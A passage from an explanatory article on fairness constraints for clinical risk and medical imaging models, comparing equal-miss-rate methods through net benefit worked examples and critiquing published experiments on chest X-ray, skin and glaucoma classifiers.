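The substitute's exact formula also matters. The one printed in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides by the number of people in each group instead of the number of sick people in each group, so it measures missed cases per person, which is the false-negative rate times the prevalence. If the disease were twice as common in one group as in another, this formula would penalize a classifier whose false-negative rates were equal.

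Training can also reduce a gap penalty by making predictions worse for the better-served group. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. It shows that each training step pushes the model to improve its predictions for the worst-served group and worsen them for the best-served group. The penalty does not favor the first change over the second, so only the ordinary loss discourages worse predictions for the best-served group.

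### Reweighting the training data

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which some patients count for more than others. For equal opportunity, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model with the usual weights.
2. Compare each group's sensitivity with the overall sensitivity.
3. Increase the reward for finding cases in a group that lags behind, and reduce it in a group that is ahead.
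4. Train a new model with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. One chooses a model to minimize its errors plus a penalty for unequal rates, and the other sets the penalties to maximize that total. Individual rounds may overcorrect, producing a model that favors A and then one that favors B, but the average over many rounds converges. The finished classifier therefore picks one of the trained models at random for each patient.

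The weights are closely related to the thresholds derived above. At a 10% threshold, finding a case is worth 0.9 and a false alarm has a penalty of 0.1. In the solution for A and B, λ/(pπ) was 0.76, so finding a case becomes worth 1.66 in B and 0.14 in A. With those weights, flagging a member of B with risk r is worthwhile when r × 1.66 is at least (1 − r) × 0.1, which is true when r is at least 5.7%. For A, the threshold is 41%. Zeng and colleagues likewise show that different thresholds, different weights or resampled training data can all lead to the same best classifier. In practice the results may differ, because a real model's scores are partly wrong, and retraining can change those scores while moving a threshold can't.

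Some clinics might object to a classifier that could give the same patient different answers on different days. As a non-random alternative, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one model for each of several values of λ and keeping the one that best balances accuracy against equality between groups. The search covers a single number for two groups under equal opportunity, but six numbers for four groups under equalized odds, which they consider too much computation.

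### Minimizing the worst group's error

Cherepanova and colleagues also describe a method that calculates the average loss in each group at each training step and adjusts the model to reduce only the highest. The group it targets can therefore change from one step to the next. The method does not add a penalty for gaps between groups.

This can help when a model has learned a rule that mainly suits the majority, as in the earlier example where a small group with a 30% risk received a shared score of 6.6%. It wouldn't close the gap between A and B. Even with exact scores, the average squared error is 0.033 in A and 0.044 in B, so training can't lower B's error below 0.044. A's error could even rise to 0.044 without affecting the result.

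*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a training penalty based on the worst group in each batch of 64 images. Among all the age, race and sex groups, the software finds the one whose sick patients have the lowest average score, where missed cases are most likely. It then compares the lowest-scoring sick patients in that group with the highest-scoring healthy patients in the whole batch. The penalty is positive if the two sets of scores overlap or are too close together, and zero otherwise. A mirror-image penalty for false alarms uses the group whose healthy members have the highest average score.

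A model can reduce a gap penalty by giving lower scores to sick patients in a better-served group, but doing so doesn't reduce this design's training objective. The model has to separate the sick from the healthy more clearly. However, the choice of worst group may depend on very few patients. About a fifth of the chest X-rays in the study had a positive label for an enlarged heart, or roughly 13 in a batch of 64, so a small group might contribute only one or two.

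### Group membership when the model is in use

All of these methods need to know each patient's group during development, but only some need it in the clinic:

| Method | Needs group membership in use? | Makes random decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gap penalty | No | No |
| Reweighted training runs | No | Usually, unless the developer keeps a single model |
| Worst-group training | No | No |

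A clinic that doesn't record patients' race, or may not use it in diagnosis, can't apply separate thresholds by race. The other methods can still treat groups differently if the measurements reveal which group a patient belongs to. For example, a model can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so even without sex as an input, it could learn to flag disease more readily in women than in men.

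Zeng and colleagues extend their derivation to cases where the classifier can't use group membership. The classifier then has to treat people with the same measurements alike, so any adjustment depends on what the measurements indicate about a person's group. If they indicate little, there is less room to change one group's false-negative rate without changing the other's.

### Why the gap can return in new patients

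A penalty can reduce only the gap measured on the training data, which large neural networks can almost memorize. When a network gives a high score to nearly every sick patient in that data, it misses almost no one in either group. The measured gap and the penalty are then both close to zero, however many cases the network would miss among new patients.

Cherepanova and colleagues observed this with models trained on CheXpert. Without any penalty, the average AUC in the training data was about 0.95 for both sexes, with a gap of only 0.002. On about 45,000 other images, the AUC fell to 0.75, so the model had learned details that didn't carry over. The average gap was still only 0.007, and an equalized-odds penalty left it unchanged. The researchers emphasize larger gaps in a separate test set, but that set has only 234 images, so chance could account for much of the difference. Their results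 are stronger evidence that the training data had little gap for the penalty to reduce than that the penalty made the models less fair.

Cherepanova and colleagues tried to prevent overfitting by calculating the penalty on patients the model had not yet seen, but a large network can overfit those patients too. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adjusting only the network's final layer, which makes the network less able to memorize the data.

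Smaller models have less of this problem. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) describes a two-layer network trained with an equal-opportunity constraint on 70% of the 6,172 defendants in its COMPAS data. The difference in sensitivity between Black and White defendants narrowed considerably among the remaining 30% too.

Small groups are difficult for every method. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gap in new patients can exceed the gap in the training data. For equal opportunity, part of the limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of *sick* people in a group's training data. In the earlier sample, with 20 cases in the small group and 380 among everyone else, this part is more than four times as large for the small group.

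Setting separate thresholds is limited by the same shortage of cases. With 20 cases, each missed case changes the false-negative rate by five percentage points, so a threshold that appears to equalize the rates may leave the true rates far apart. Developers should also set thresholds using patients who were not in the training data, because a model that has memorized its training patients will miss far fewer cases among them than among new patients.

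## What equal false-negative rates cost on paper

With a single 10% threshold, the classifier misses 18% of the cases in group A and 54% in group B. A clinic can equalize these rates by flagging more people in B or fewer in A. To bring B's rate down to 18%, it has to flag 6,000 more people there, all with a 3% risk, which finds 180 more cases and raises 5,820 more false alarms. To bring A's rate up to 54%, it stops flagging 439 of the 1,000 people with a 41% risk, which misses 180 more cases and avoids 259 false alarms. For all 20,000 people together, the results are:

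| | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 640 | 1,360 | 91.4% |
| Flag more of B (both miss rates 18%) | 820 | 7,180 | 63.2% |
| Flag fewer of A (both miss rates 54%) | 460 | 1,101 | 91.8% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy rises when the clinic misses 180 more of A's cases, and it is highest when the clinic flags nobody, as in the first screening example. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which makes sense only at a threshold of 50%. Someone with a 41% risk is more likely to be healthy than sick, so accuracy rises when the clinic stops flagging such people, even though they need the follow-up test most.

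Since flagging nobody also satisfies equal opportunity, a developer who measured cost in accuracy would conclude that equal rates are free.

Van Calster and colleagues call a performance measure improper if a model with wrong scores can be expected to beat one with correct scores. A model that gave all 20,000 people a score of 5% would flag nobody, yet its accuracy would be 95%, compared with 91.4% for the exact scores. Van Calster and colleagues examined 11 measures based on the confusion table and found all 11 improper at most thresholds a clinic would use.

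Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy people left unflagged, is a common substitute when a disease is rare. It implies a threshold equal to the prevalence, here 5%. It is higher for flagging more of B (72%) than for flagging fewer of A (70%), but a clinic whose threshold is 10% should prefer flagging fewer of A. The F1 score has a similar problem. It is higher for flagging everybody (0.10) than for flagging nobody (0), although flagging everybody would raise 19 false alarms for every case found. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) compares the score with net benefit in a cancer detection scenario and argues against the score in general.

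### Net benefit

Net benefit weighs the two errors at the rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / people screened

At a 10% threshold, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. The single threshold finds 640 cases and raises 1,360 false alarms per 20,000 people, which gives 640 − 1,360/9, or about 489 net cases. This is equivalent to finding 489 cases with no false alarms. The maximum is 1,000, which would require finding every case with no false alarms.

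| Net cases found (rounded) | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 344 | 144 | 489 |
| Flag more of B | 344 | −322 | 22 |
| Flag fewer of A | 193 | 144 | 338 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flagging more members of B eliminates almost all of the program's value, and the entire loss falls on B. The clinic raises 32 false alarms for each extra case it finds, while its threshold allows only nine. By that standard, B would be better off with no screening. Flagging fewer members of A loses much less value in total, but it doesn't help B.

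*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging a model's fairness by comparing net benefit across groups, and trying to raise the lowest figure. Neither way of equalizing the rates raises it. It starts at 144, for B, and either stays there or drops to −322.

These results depend on the threshold. Below about 5.6%, where one missed case counts for at least 17 false alarms, flagging more of B becomes the less harmful way to equalize miss rates. A clinic with a quick, painless follow-up test might well choose a threshold that low. Anyone who thinks 180 extra cases are worth 5,820 harmless tests, and so finds the figure of −322 absurd, is objecting to the 10% threshold. At a threshold of 3% or less, the clinic should flag everyone in B whether or not it wants equal rates.

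### What AUC leaves out

The AUC for all 20,000 people is 0.83 in every row of the table above, even though net cases fall from 489 to 22. It stays the same because equalizing the rates after training changes who gets a follow-up test but not the scores.

A training penalty does change the scores, but AUC is still a poor measure of the resulting loss in net benefit. Suppose a penalized model gave the same score, 32%, to the higher-risk people in both groups. AUC would fall from 0.832 to 0.827, although every decision at the 10% threshold would stay the same. If a model instead wrongly gave B's higher-risk people a score of 9% rather than 23%, the order of the scores, and so the AUC, would not change, but the clinic would flag nobody in B, and net benefit would fall from 489 to 344.

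Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC as a measure of how well scores separate the sick from the healthy, but no AUC is high enough to prove that a model is useful. They recommend reporting it with calibration and net benefit. However, *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that clinical utility gets little attention in fairness assessments of predictive models.

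### Where the cost comes from

By the earlier derivation, flagging a person with risk r is worth r − t, in units of benefit plus harm. Dividing by 1 − t converts this to cases found. Reversing the right decision about that person therefore costs the distance between their risk and the threshold, and the total is

cost = sum of |r − t| / (1 − t) over everyone whose decision changes

Flagging more of B changes 6,000 decisions about people whose risk is 7 percentage points below the threshold, which lowers net benefit by 6,000 × 0.07 / 0.9 = 467. Flagging fewer of A changes only 439 decisions, but these people are 31 points above the threshold, so net benefit falls by 439 × 0.31 / 0.9 = 151. These losses are the differences between the totals in the net benefit table.

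Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, prove a general version of this formula for the best classifier that satisfies a given constraint. The loss in net benefit depends on both how many decisions change and how close the affected people are to the threshold. Biswas and colleagues found that stronger group constraints raised the share of decisions that depart from a single threshold on true risk. By that measure, flagging more of B changes about 14 times as many decisions as flagging fewer of A (30% against 2.2%). It loses only three times as much net benefit, because the people affected are closer to the threshold.

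How many decisions must change, and for whom, depends on how closely the measurements that predict the disease also predict the group, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. For equal opportunity, only alignment among sick people matters. If the mix of groups among sick people is the same whatever their measurements show, any rule based on those measurements will find the same share of each group's cases, so there is nothing to correct. But if the sick people with clear signs of disease mostly belong to one group, the clinic can find more of the other group's cases only by flagging people with weaker signs, who are less likely to be sick.

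Menon and Williamson stress that this trade-off is inherent to the problem, so no training method can do better than the limit with the same measurements. Sharma and colleagues show how to estimate the limit from risk scores and group membership alone, before developers try any method. In their experiments, the estimated limit was generally below the error rates of existing methods, so a developer can see how much of a model's loss was avoidable.

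Their main results, however, concern plain accuracy and assume that some people in every group have a risk above 50%. That isn't true of A and B and often won't be true in screening, so a clinic would have to redo the calculation at its own threshold.

Learning a constrained classifier from a limited sample adds further error. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proves that this error grows with λ, the weight on sensitivity from the earlier derivation. The developer can only estimate each group's risks, and errors in those estimates matter more when the constraint distorts the decisions more.

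### When equal rates cost nothing

A constraint doesn't reduce performance when the best unconstrained classifier already satisfies it, because no decision has to change. The clearest case is perfect separation, where every risk is 0% or 100%. The classifier then misses nobody in either group, even if the disease is much more common in one of them. False-negative rates are also equal when people below the threshold account for the same share of total risk in each group.

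Most constraints allow some tolerance, which widens the range of situations in which nothing is lost. For A and B, a rule that permitted a gap of 36 points would change nothing. If the clinic narrows the gap by flagging fewer of A, each point below 36 loses about 4.2 net cases, so halving the gap loses 76 and closing it loses 151. Menon and Williamson prove that for this kind of constraint, the loss from each equal step toward equality is at least as large as the loss from the one before.

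"Best" means the best that the available inputs allow, and changing the inputs can change the answer. In the earlier scan example, a group-blind model has equal error rates automatically, so requiring them doesn't reduce its net benefit. But at the 10% threshold, that net benefit is 544 cases per 20,000 people, compared with 640 for a model that uses age and misses every case among the young. Leaving age out to get equal error rates therefore lowers net benefit by 96 cases per 20,000 people.

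A constraint can also seem to have no downside because the starting model was worse than it could have been. For example, the faulty model that gives B's higher-risk people a score of 9% misses all of B's cases, so the gap in miss rates between the groups is 82 points. A penalty that pushed B's scores up might get those 1,000 people flagged, which would cut the gap to 36 points and raise net benefit from 344 to 489. The whole gain would come from correcting the model's mistake, and a developer would get the same gain by simply recalibrating the scores.

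Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, where they trained models to predict heart attacks and strokes. A light penalty for unequal error rates left net benefit about the same, and perhaps slightly higher at one threshold. The unpenalized model had overestimated risk, and the penalty happened to reduce the overestimation. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to account for such errors in estimated risk, no penalized model did better than the unpenalized one.

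Ordinary training leaves room for this kind of improvement because it optimizes scores across the whole range of risk, without special emphasis on the threshold. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) explore training models directly on a smoothed version of net benefit. A model trained that way might be a fairer baseline for measuring how much a constraint reduces performance.

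### Why small shifts are cheap

A and B are an unfavorable case because nobody has a risk between 3% and 23%. To find more of B's cases, the clinic has to flag people with a risk of 3% or less, whom it has good reason not to flag. Where risk varies continuously, some people are always just below the threshold, and flagging them does almost no net harm because the test's expected benefit nearly equals its expected harm.

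Suppose that a clinic lowers its threshold from t to t − δ, and that near the threshold there are h people per unit of risk. The number of people newly flagged is about h × δ. Their risks range from t down to t − δ, so on average they are δ/2 below the old threshold. Multiplying these gives

loss ≈ ½ × h × δ² / (1 − t)

Raising the threshold by δ costs the same. The loss grows with the square of the shift, while the number of extra cases found grows roughly in proportion to the shift itself. With 100 people at each percentage point of risk (h = 10,000) and an original threshold of 10%, the figures are:

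| New threshold | Extra people flagged | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Net cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 200 | 18 | 182 | 2.2 |
| 6% | 400 | 32 | 368 | 8.9 |

If closing the gap completely required a 6% threshold, stopping at 8% would find more than half of the extra cases with a quarter of the loss. This is a good reason to check how much loss each further point of reduction in the gap adds before insisting on a gap of zero.

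Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, value detecting a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a test, and suggest that a test costs roughly $100, including the patient's time. Equalizing the miss rates would require a testing threshold of 0.9% risk for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Testing a White patient with a 0.9% risk would bring an expected benefit of $63, for a net loss of $37. Not testing an Asian patient with a risk just under 2.5% would forgo an expected net gain of about $75. These are the largest losses any individual would face. Most people affected would lose less, and those outside the range between the old and new thresholds would lose nothing.

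Coots and colleagues found the same effect while studying a different question, what a model gains from using race and ethnicity. Leaving out race and ethnicity made some scores badly wrong. For example, Asian patients with a score of 1% had a risk of about 2%. But the share of patients who got the same recommendation either way ranged from 84% (Asian) to 97% (Black), and most of the others were close to the threshold. The better scores were worth only about $1.50 per person on average, and about $8 per Asian patient.

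Larger threshold shifts can hurt both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel worked out the best way to equalize false-positive rates in their data on Florida defendants, assuming that 25% was the right threshold for detention. One group's threshold had to fall to 17% and the other's rise to 31%. Both thresholds would then be some way from the right one, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can hurt everyone. Similarly, when a screening clinic moves two groups' thresholds in opposite directions, one group gets more false alarms than the extra cases found justify, and the clinic misses cases in the other group that were worth finding.

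### When follow-up tests are scarce

The approximation also assumes that the clinic's threshold is the point of indifference, where a test does as much good as harm. A clinic without enough staff or scanners has to set its threshold higher, so even people just below it would benefit from a test. In an example from Coots and colleagues, a budget that covers only the riskiest half of Americans would raise the diabetes threshold to about 6%, where a person gains $320 from a $100 test. People who lose their place because of a small shift in the threshold therefore lose more, and using race in the model becomes about ten times as valuable to minority patients.

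A limit on tests also changes who gains from equal miss rates. Suppose the clinic for A and B can test only 1,000 people. It does the most good overall by testing A's 1,000 higher-risk members, which yields 344 net cases but misses every case in B. To equalize the miss rates, at about 71%, it would test 359 of those people and 641 of B's higher-risk members. The total would fall to 216 net cases, but B's share would rise from 0 to 93. With unlimited tests, equal rates left B no better off or much worse off, whereas here B gains at A's expense. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* recommends plotting this trade-off to show how much total benefit a clinic would give up for each improvement in the worst-off group's benefit.

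## What experiments with constrained medical models found

At a 10% threshold, equalizing the miss rates of groups A and B lowered net benefit whichever way the clinic did it. But the risk scores for both groups were exact. Real models produce scores with errors, and a constraint might correct some of those errors or add more. To find out which, researchers train models on the same data with and without a constraint and compare the results.

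A constrained model can narrow the gap in miss rates while leaving both groups worse off. Suppose the original model misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another, and the constrained version misses 35% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but both miss rates rise. This is an extreme form of leveling down, which usually means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Detecting this requires each group's miss rate, but many studies report only the gap and the AUC.

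### Models that got worse for everyone

Early experiments often found leveling down. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction* (2021), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained models on several health record databases and penalized differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. The penalties nearly always worsened several measures of performance within the groups. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The methods that equalized performance across groups did so by making it worse for every group.

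Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, showed the same thing with photographs of faces. They trained several classifiers, varying the strength of the penalty for unequal sensitivity between men and women. As the gap in sensitivity shrank, accuracy fell in both groups, including the worse-served one.

Their explanation is overfitting, as with the CheXpert models described earlier. The gap is almost absent in the training images, so the penalty has little to correct, and the gap in new images comes almost entirely from variance. The penalty can still disturb the training and make the model worse. A model bad enough to flag people at random has the same sensitivity in every group.

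This argument depends on every image having one correct label that a perfect classifier could learn. Many medical images don't show conclusively who is sick, so a medical model can also have an irreducible gap. Either way, Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy in the worst-served group alongside the gap. They warn against reporting only that group's sensitivity, because a model can raise sensitivity by flagging more people.

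*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven training methods on ten medical image datasets. Methods designed to reduce bias did not significantly improve fairness over standard training, whether or not the test patients resembled the training patients. However, the rule for choosing the final model could have a significant effect. Training produces many versions of a model, and keeping the one with the best overall performance may leave a different gap between groups than keeping the one that does best for the worst-served group. If researchers use the second rule only for the constrained model, they may credit the constraint with an improvement that came from the choice of version.

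Raising accuracy for the worst-served group can also make some of a model's positive results less reliable. Nadis's *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* describes an MIT team's tests of 20 methods on a dozen datasets. Raising accuracy in the worst-served group lowered what the team calls worst-case precision. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct.

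### Equal miss rates within one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues got better results in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four labels, four patient attributes, six training methods and a range of settings. They compared miss rates between large groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

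The standard model for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 points between those two age groups. Two methods, worst-group training and adversarial training, closed the gap while keeping the AUC about the same. Adversarial training adds a second network, trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation, and penalizes the first network when the prediction is correct. More generally, developers could get a much smaller gap by accepting a slightly lower AUC, which is consistent with the earlier calculations for small threshold shifts.

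Among models that predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger calibration differences between groups (correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race). Their F1 scores were also lower, and models for fluid around the lungs showed the same trend. F1 is a poor measure, but the calibration problem is serious because a clinic that applied one threshold to everybody would test too many people in one group or too few in another.

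Yang and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each training method to maximize the F1 score. Their results therefore don't show how many cases a constrained model would miss at a threshold a clinic had fixed in advance.

### Taking a model to another hospital

The researchers then tested the Boston models on five other collections of chest X-rays. Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but small gaps in Boston were a less reliable sign of small gaps elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related.

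The correlation between the Boston gap and the outside gap varied widely. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs across age groups, but −0.50 for detecting pneumothorax across groups defined by both sex and race. Chest drains may be part of the reason, since models use them as a sign of pneumothorax and hospitals differ in which patients have them. Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

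A gap in miss rates can appear when a model is used in a new place. One model, trained on the Stanford collection to recognize "no finding", missed disease about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its miss rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness check at Stanford would not have revealed that this gap would appear.

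Developers usually have no data from the hospitals that will later use their model, so they have to choose a model using the data they have. Yang and colleagues compared rules for making this choice in 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller outside gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes that information, also did better than the other methods.

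This advice is plausible but less certain than the reported statistics make it look. The reported p-value for comparing the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, far smaller than 42 results per rule could produce. The researchers seem to have treated 1,000 random resamples as separate observations, as in the CheXzero study. The collections were also labeled in different ways, so some of the gaps that appeared or disappeared may come from the labels rather than the patients.

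Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test their models on outside data. They recommended that hospitals keep monitoring a model's performance in each group once it is in use.

### Fewer missed skin cancers

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging recent results in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. Their method penalizes differences between patient groups in how strongly a model prefers the correct diagnosis to the alternative. It requires each patient's group label during training but not in the clinic.

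They first tested it on 10,015 images of skin lesions, with six groups based on age and sex. The largest difference in sensitivity between any two groups fell from 50 to 26 points, while the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. They also report how many cancers the models missed among 1,990 test images:

| Group | Cancers | Missed after standard training | Missed after constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
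| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 (38%) | 2 (15%) |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 (18%) | 9 (13%) |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 (38%) | 2 (25%) |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 (15%) | 9 (14%) |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 (16%) | 21 (12%) |
| Everyone | 379 | 64 (17%) | 46 (12%) |

No group did worse, and the constrained model missed 18 fewer cancers in total. This is the opposite of leveling down.

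The change in the gap is much less certain. The counts in the table imply that it fell from 28 to 20 points, not from 50 to 26. The researchers trained each model three times, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs. The gap also depends on very few patients. If the constrained model had missed one more of the eight cancers in young men, the gap in the table would have been 32 points, wider than after standard training. With one fewer miss, it would have been 10.

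Zhang, Dunn and colleagues nevertheless report a z-score of 16 for the narrowing, which would leave no doubt that it was real. Treating 50% and 26% as shares of all 1,990 test images gives that score, but it overstates the evidence, because only sick patients count toward a miss rate and the two youngest groups had 21 cancers between them.

The improvement in AUC may say more about the standard model than about the constraint. The researchers also tried six other fairness methods on the same images:

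| Method | AUC | Largest sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 50 points |
| Resampling small groups | 0.96 | 31 |
| Reweighting groups | 0.97 | 28 |
| Balancing accuracy across groups | 0.92 | 31 |
| Worst-group training | 0.92 | 46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 42 |
| Adversarial training within each diagnosis | 0.97 | 27 |
| The new method | 0.97 | 26 |

Four of the six methods also beat standard training on AUC. The original model probably wasn't very good, since so many different changes improved its ranking of patients. Reweighting, one of the oldest methods, did almost as well as the new method on both measures.

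The researchers then tested the standard and constrained models on about 12,000 skin images from another collection. The standard model's AUC fell to 0.77 and the constrained model's to 0.76, so the constrained model no longer ranked patients better. It still had the smaller gap, at 15 points against 23. The standard model's gap had been 50 points on the original images, where it performed far better overall. Chance in the smallest groups could explain part of that difference.

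The study doesn't give either model's number of false alarms, so readers can't calculate net benefit from it. The constrained model's higher AUC on the original images makes it unlikely that the model found more cancers only by flagging more people.

### Equal results from weak glaucoma models

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues also tested their method on 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye, this time with eight groups based on age, sex and race. They report that the largest sensitivity gap fell from 41 to 31 points. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be due to chance.

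The counts are less encouraging than the headline figures. After standard training, the model missed 549 of 721 glaucoma cases (76%), and after constrained training it missed 521 (72%). The miss rate fell a little in every group, but it fell more in groups where it was already lower. It went from 95% to 92% among White women under 60 and from 65% to 60% among non-White men over 60, so the gap between them widened slightly, from 30 to 32 percentage points. The counts cover 1,626 patients, although the test set had 2,032, which may be why they disagree with the headline figures.

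A model that misses 72% of cases is no use for screening. A lower threshold would find more cases, but it would also change the gap in miss rates between groups and the number of false alarms.

The same experiment included two versions of FairCLIP, an earlier fairness method for vision-language models. Both had a lower AUC (0.67) and a wider gap than the standard model. The gap was 43 points for the version that targeted race and 66 points for the one that targeted age, sex and race.

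A model can also have a small gap because it performs badly for everyone. When Zhang, Dunn and colleagues trained eight vision-language models on skin images without any constraint, AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.43, but the sensitivity gap widened in seven of them. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the model that gained 0.43 must have started at 0.57 or lower, and guessing gives 0.5.

Gu and colleagues report an apparent success of this kind. They trained a vision-language model to answer whether a patient had glaucoma, and giving small ethnic groups more weight cut the largest difference in accuracy between groups from 3.8 to 1.2 percentage points. But overall accuracy was only 53%, when guessing would give 50%. About 86 of the 2,000 test patients were Hispanic, so one more correct answer would change that group's accuracy by 1.2 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so a change of this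 size could easily be due to chance.

In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) report smaller disparities and strong diagnostic performance on the same public collection of eye images that Zhang, Dunn and colleagues used. On a second, private collection, the fairness advantage remained, but the paper describes diagnostic performance only as "within a competitive range". One of its two measures of disparity is the difference in selection rates, which reveals little about missed cases.

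### Small losses with the worst-group penalty

Kurian and colleagues tested their worst-group penalty on 3,300 eye scans and 82,282 chest X-rays, and compared it with five other methods. They measured disparity on a scale where 0 means that all groups have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate. The figures below are averages over age, race and sex:

| Method | Disparity, eye scans | Change in AUC | Disparity, chest X-rays | Change in AUC |
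|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Adjusting the mix of groups in each batch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| Worst-group training | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Retraining on misclassified patients | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Removing group information by another method | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
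| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

All six methods reduced disparity and lowered the AUC. The new penalty reduced disparity the most and lowered the AUC the least. A stronger penalty reduced disparity further but lowered the AUC more.

The disparity measure makes these results hard to translate into missed cases. Disparity is 1 minus the average of two ratios, the lowest sensitivity divided by the highest and the lowest false-positive rate divided by the highest. Suppose two groups have sensitivities of 64% and 80% and false-positive rates of 5% and 10%. Disparity is then 1 − (0.8 + 0.5)/2, or 0.35. If both false-positive rates rose by 10 percentage points, to 15% and 20%, disparity would fall to about 0.23. The model would look much fairer, although it found no more cases and raised more false alarms in both groups.

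This may not be the whole explanation, because a second measure, which compares sensitivity and the share of healthy people left unflagged, also improved. But Kurian and colleagues give no error rates for individual groups, so readers can't tell whether results got better for the worst-served groups or worse for the others.

The chest X-rays also came only from patients with at least one of three conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed area of lung. Every patient without an enlarged heart therefore had at least one of the other two. Most people in a screening program would have none of these conditions, and the losses there could be larger or smaller.

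### Moving thresholds after training

Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't change the model's scores, but the results depend heavily on how developers choose and test the thresholds. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a widely used program for setting such thresholds in eight evaluations, using seven data sources. The only evaluation concerning health used survey data on 15,830 people to predict who would make heavy use of health care, a task that raises the same technical problems as diagnosis.

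For that task, requiring equal error rates changed little. The largest racial difference in error rates fell from 3.4 to 3.0 points for one kind of model and from 5.6 to 3.9 for another, but rose from 5.3 to 7.1 for a random forest.

Requiring the program to flag equal shares of each group had larger effects. The difference between those shares fell to about 1 percentage point for two models but rose from 9 to 25 points for the random forest. The random forest had almost memorized its training records, and the program had chosen the thresholds using those same records. When Narla chose the thresholds using other records, the difference fell from 9 points to 4.

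Small groups distorted the results elsewhere. The test set for one evaluation, which used the COMPAS data, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's largest difference in error rates was 100 points with those groups included and 30 points without them. Across all eight evaluations, 14 models started with a difference of more than 20 points in the share of each group flagged, and the equal-shares constraint appeared to help only nine of them. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, it helped 13. Counting very small groups can therefore make a useful constraint look harmful or a useless one look successful.

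Four other models started with differences of less than 5 points, and the constraint made three of them worse. Correcting a difference that small may introduce more error than it removes.

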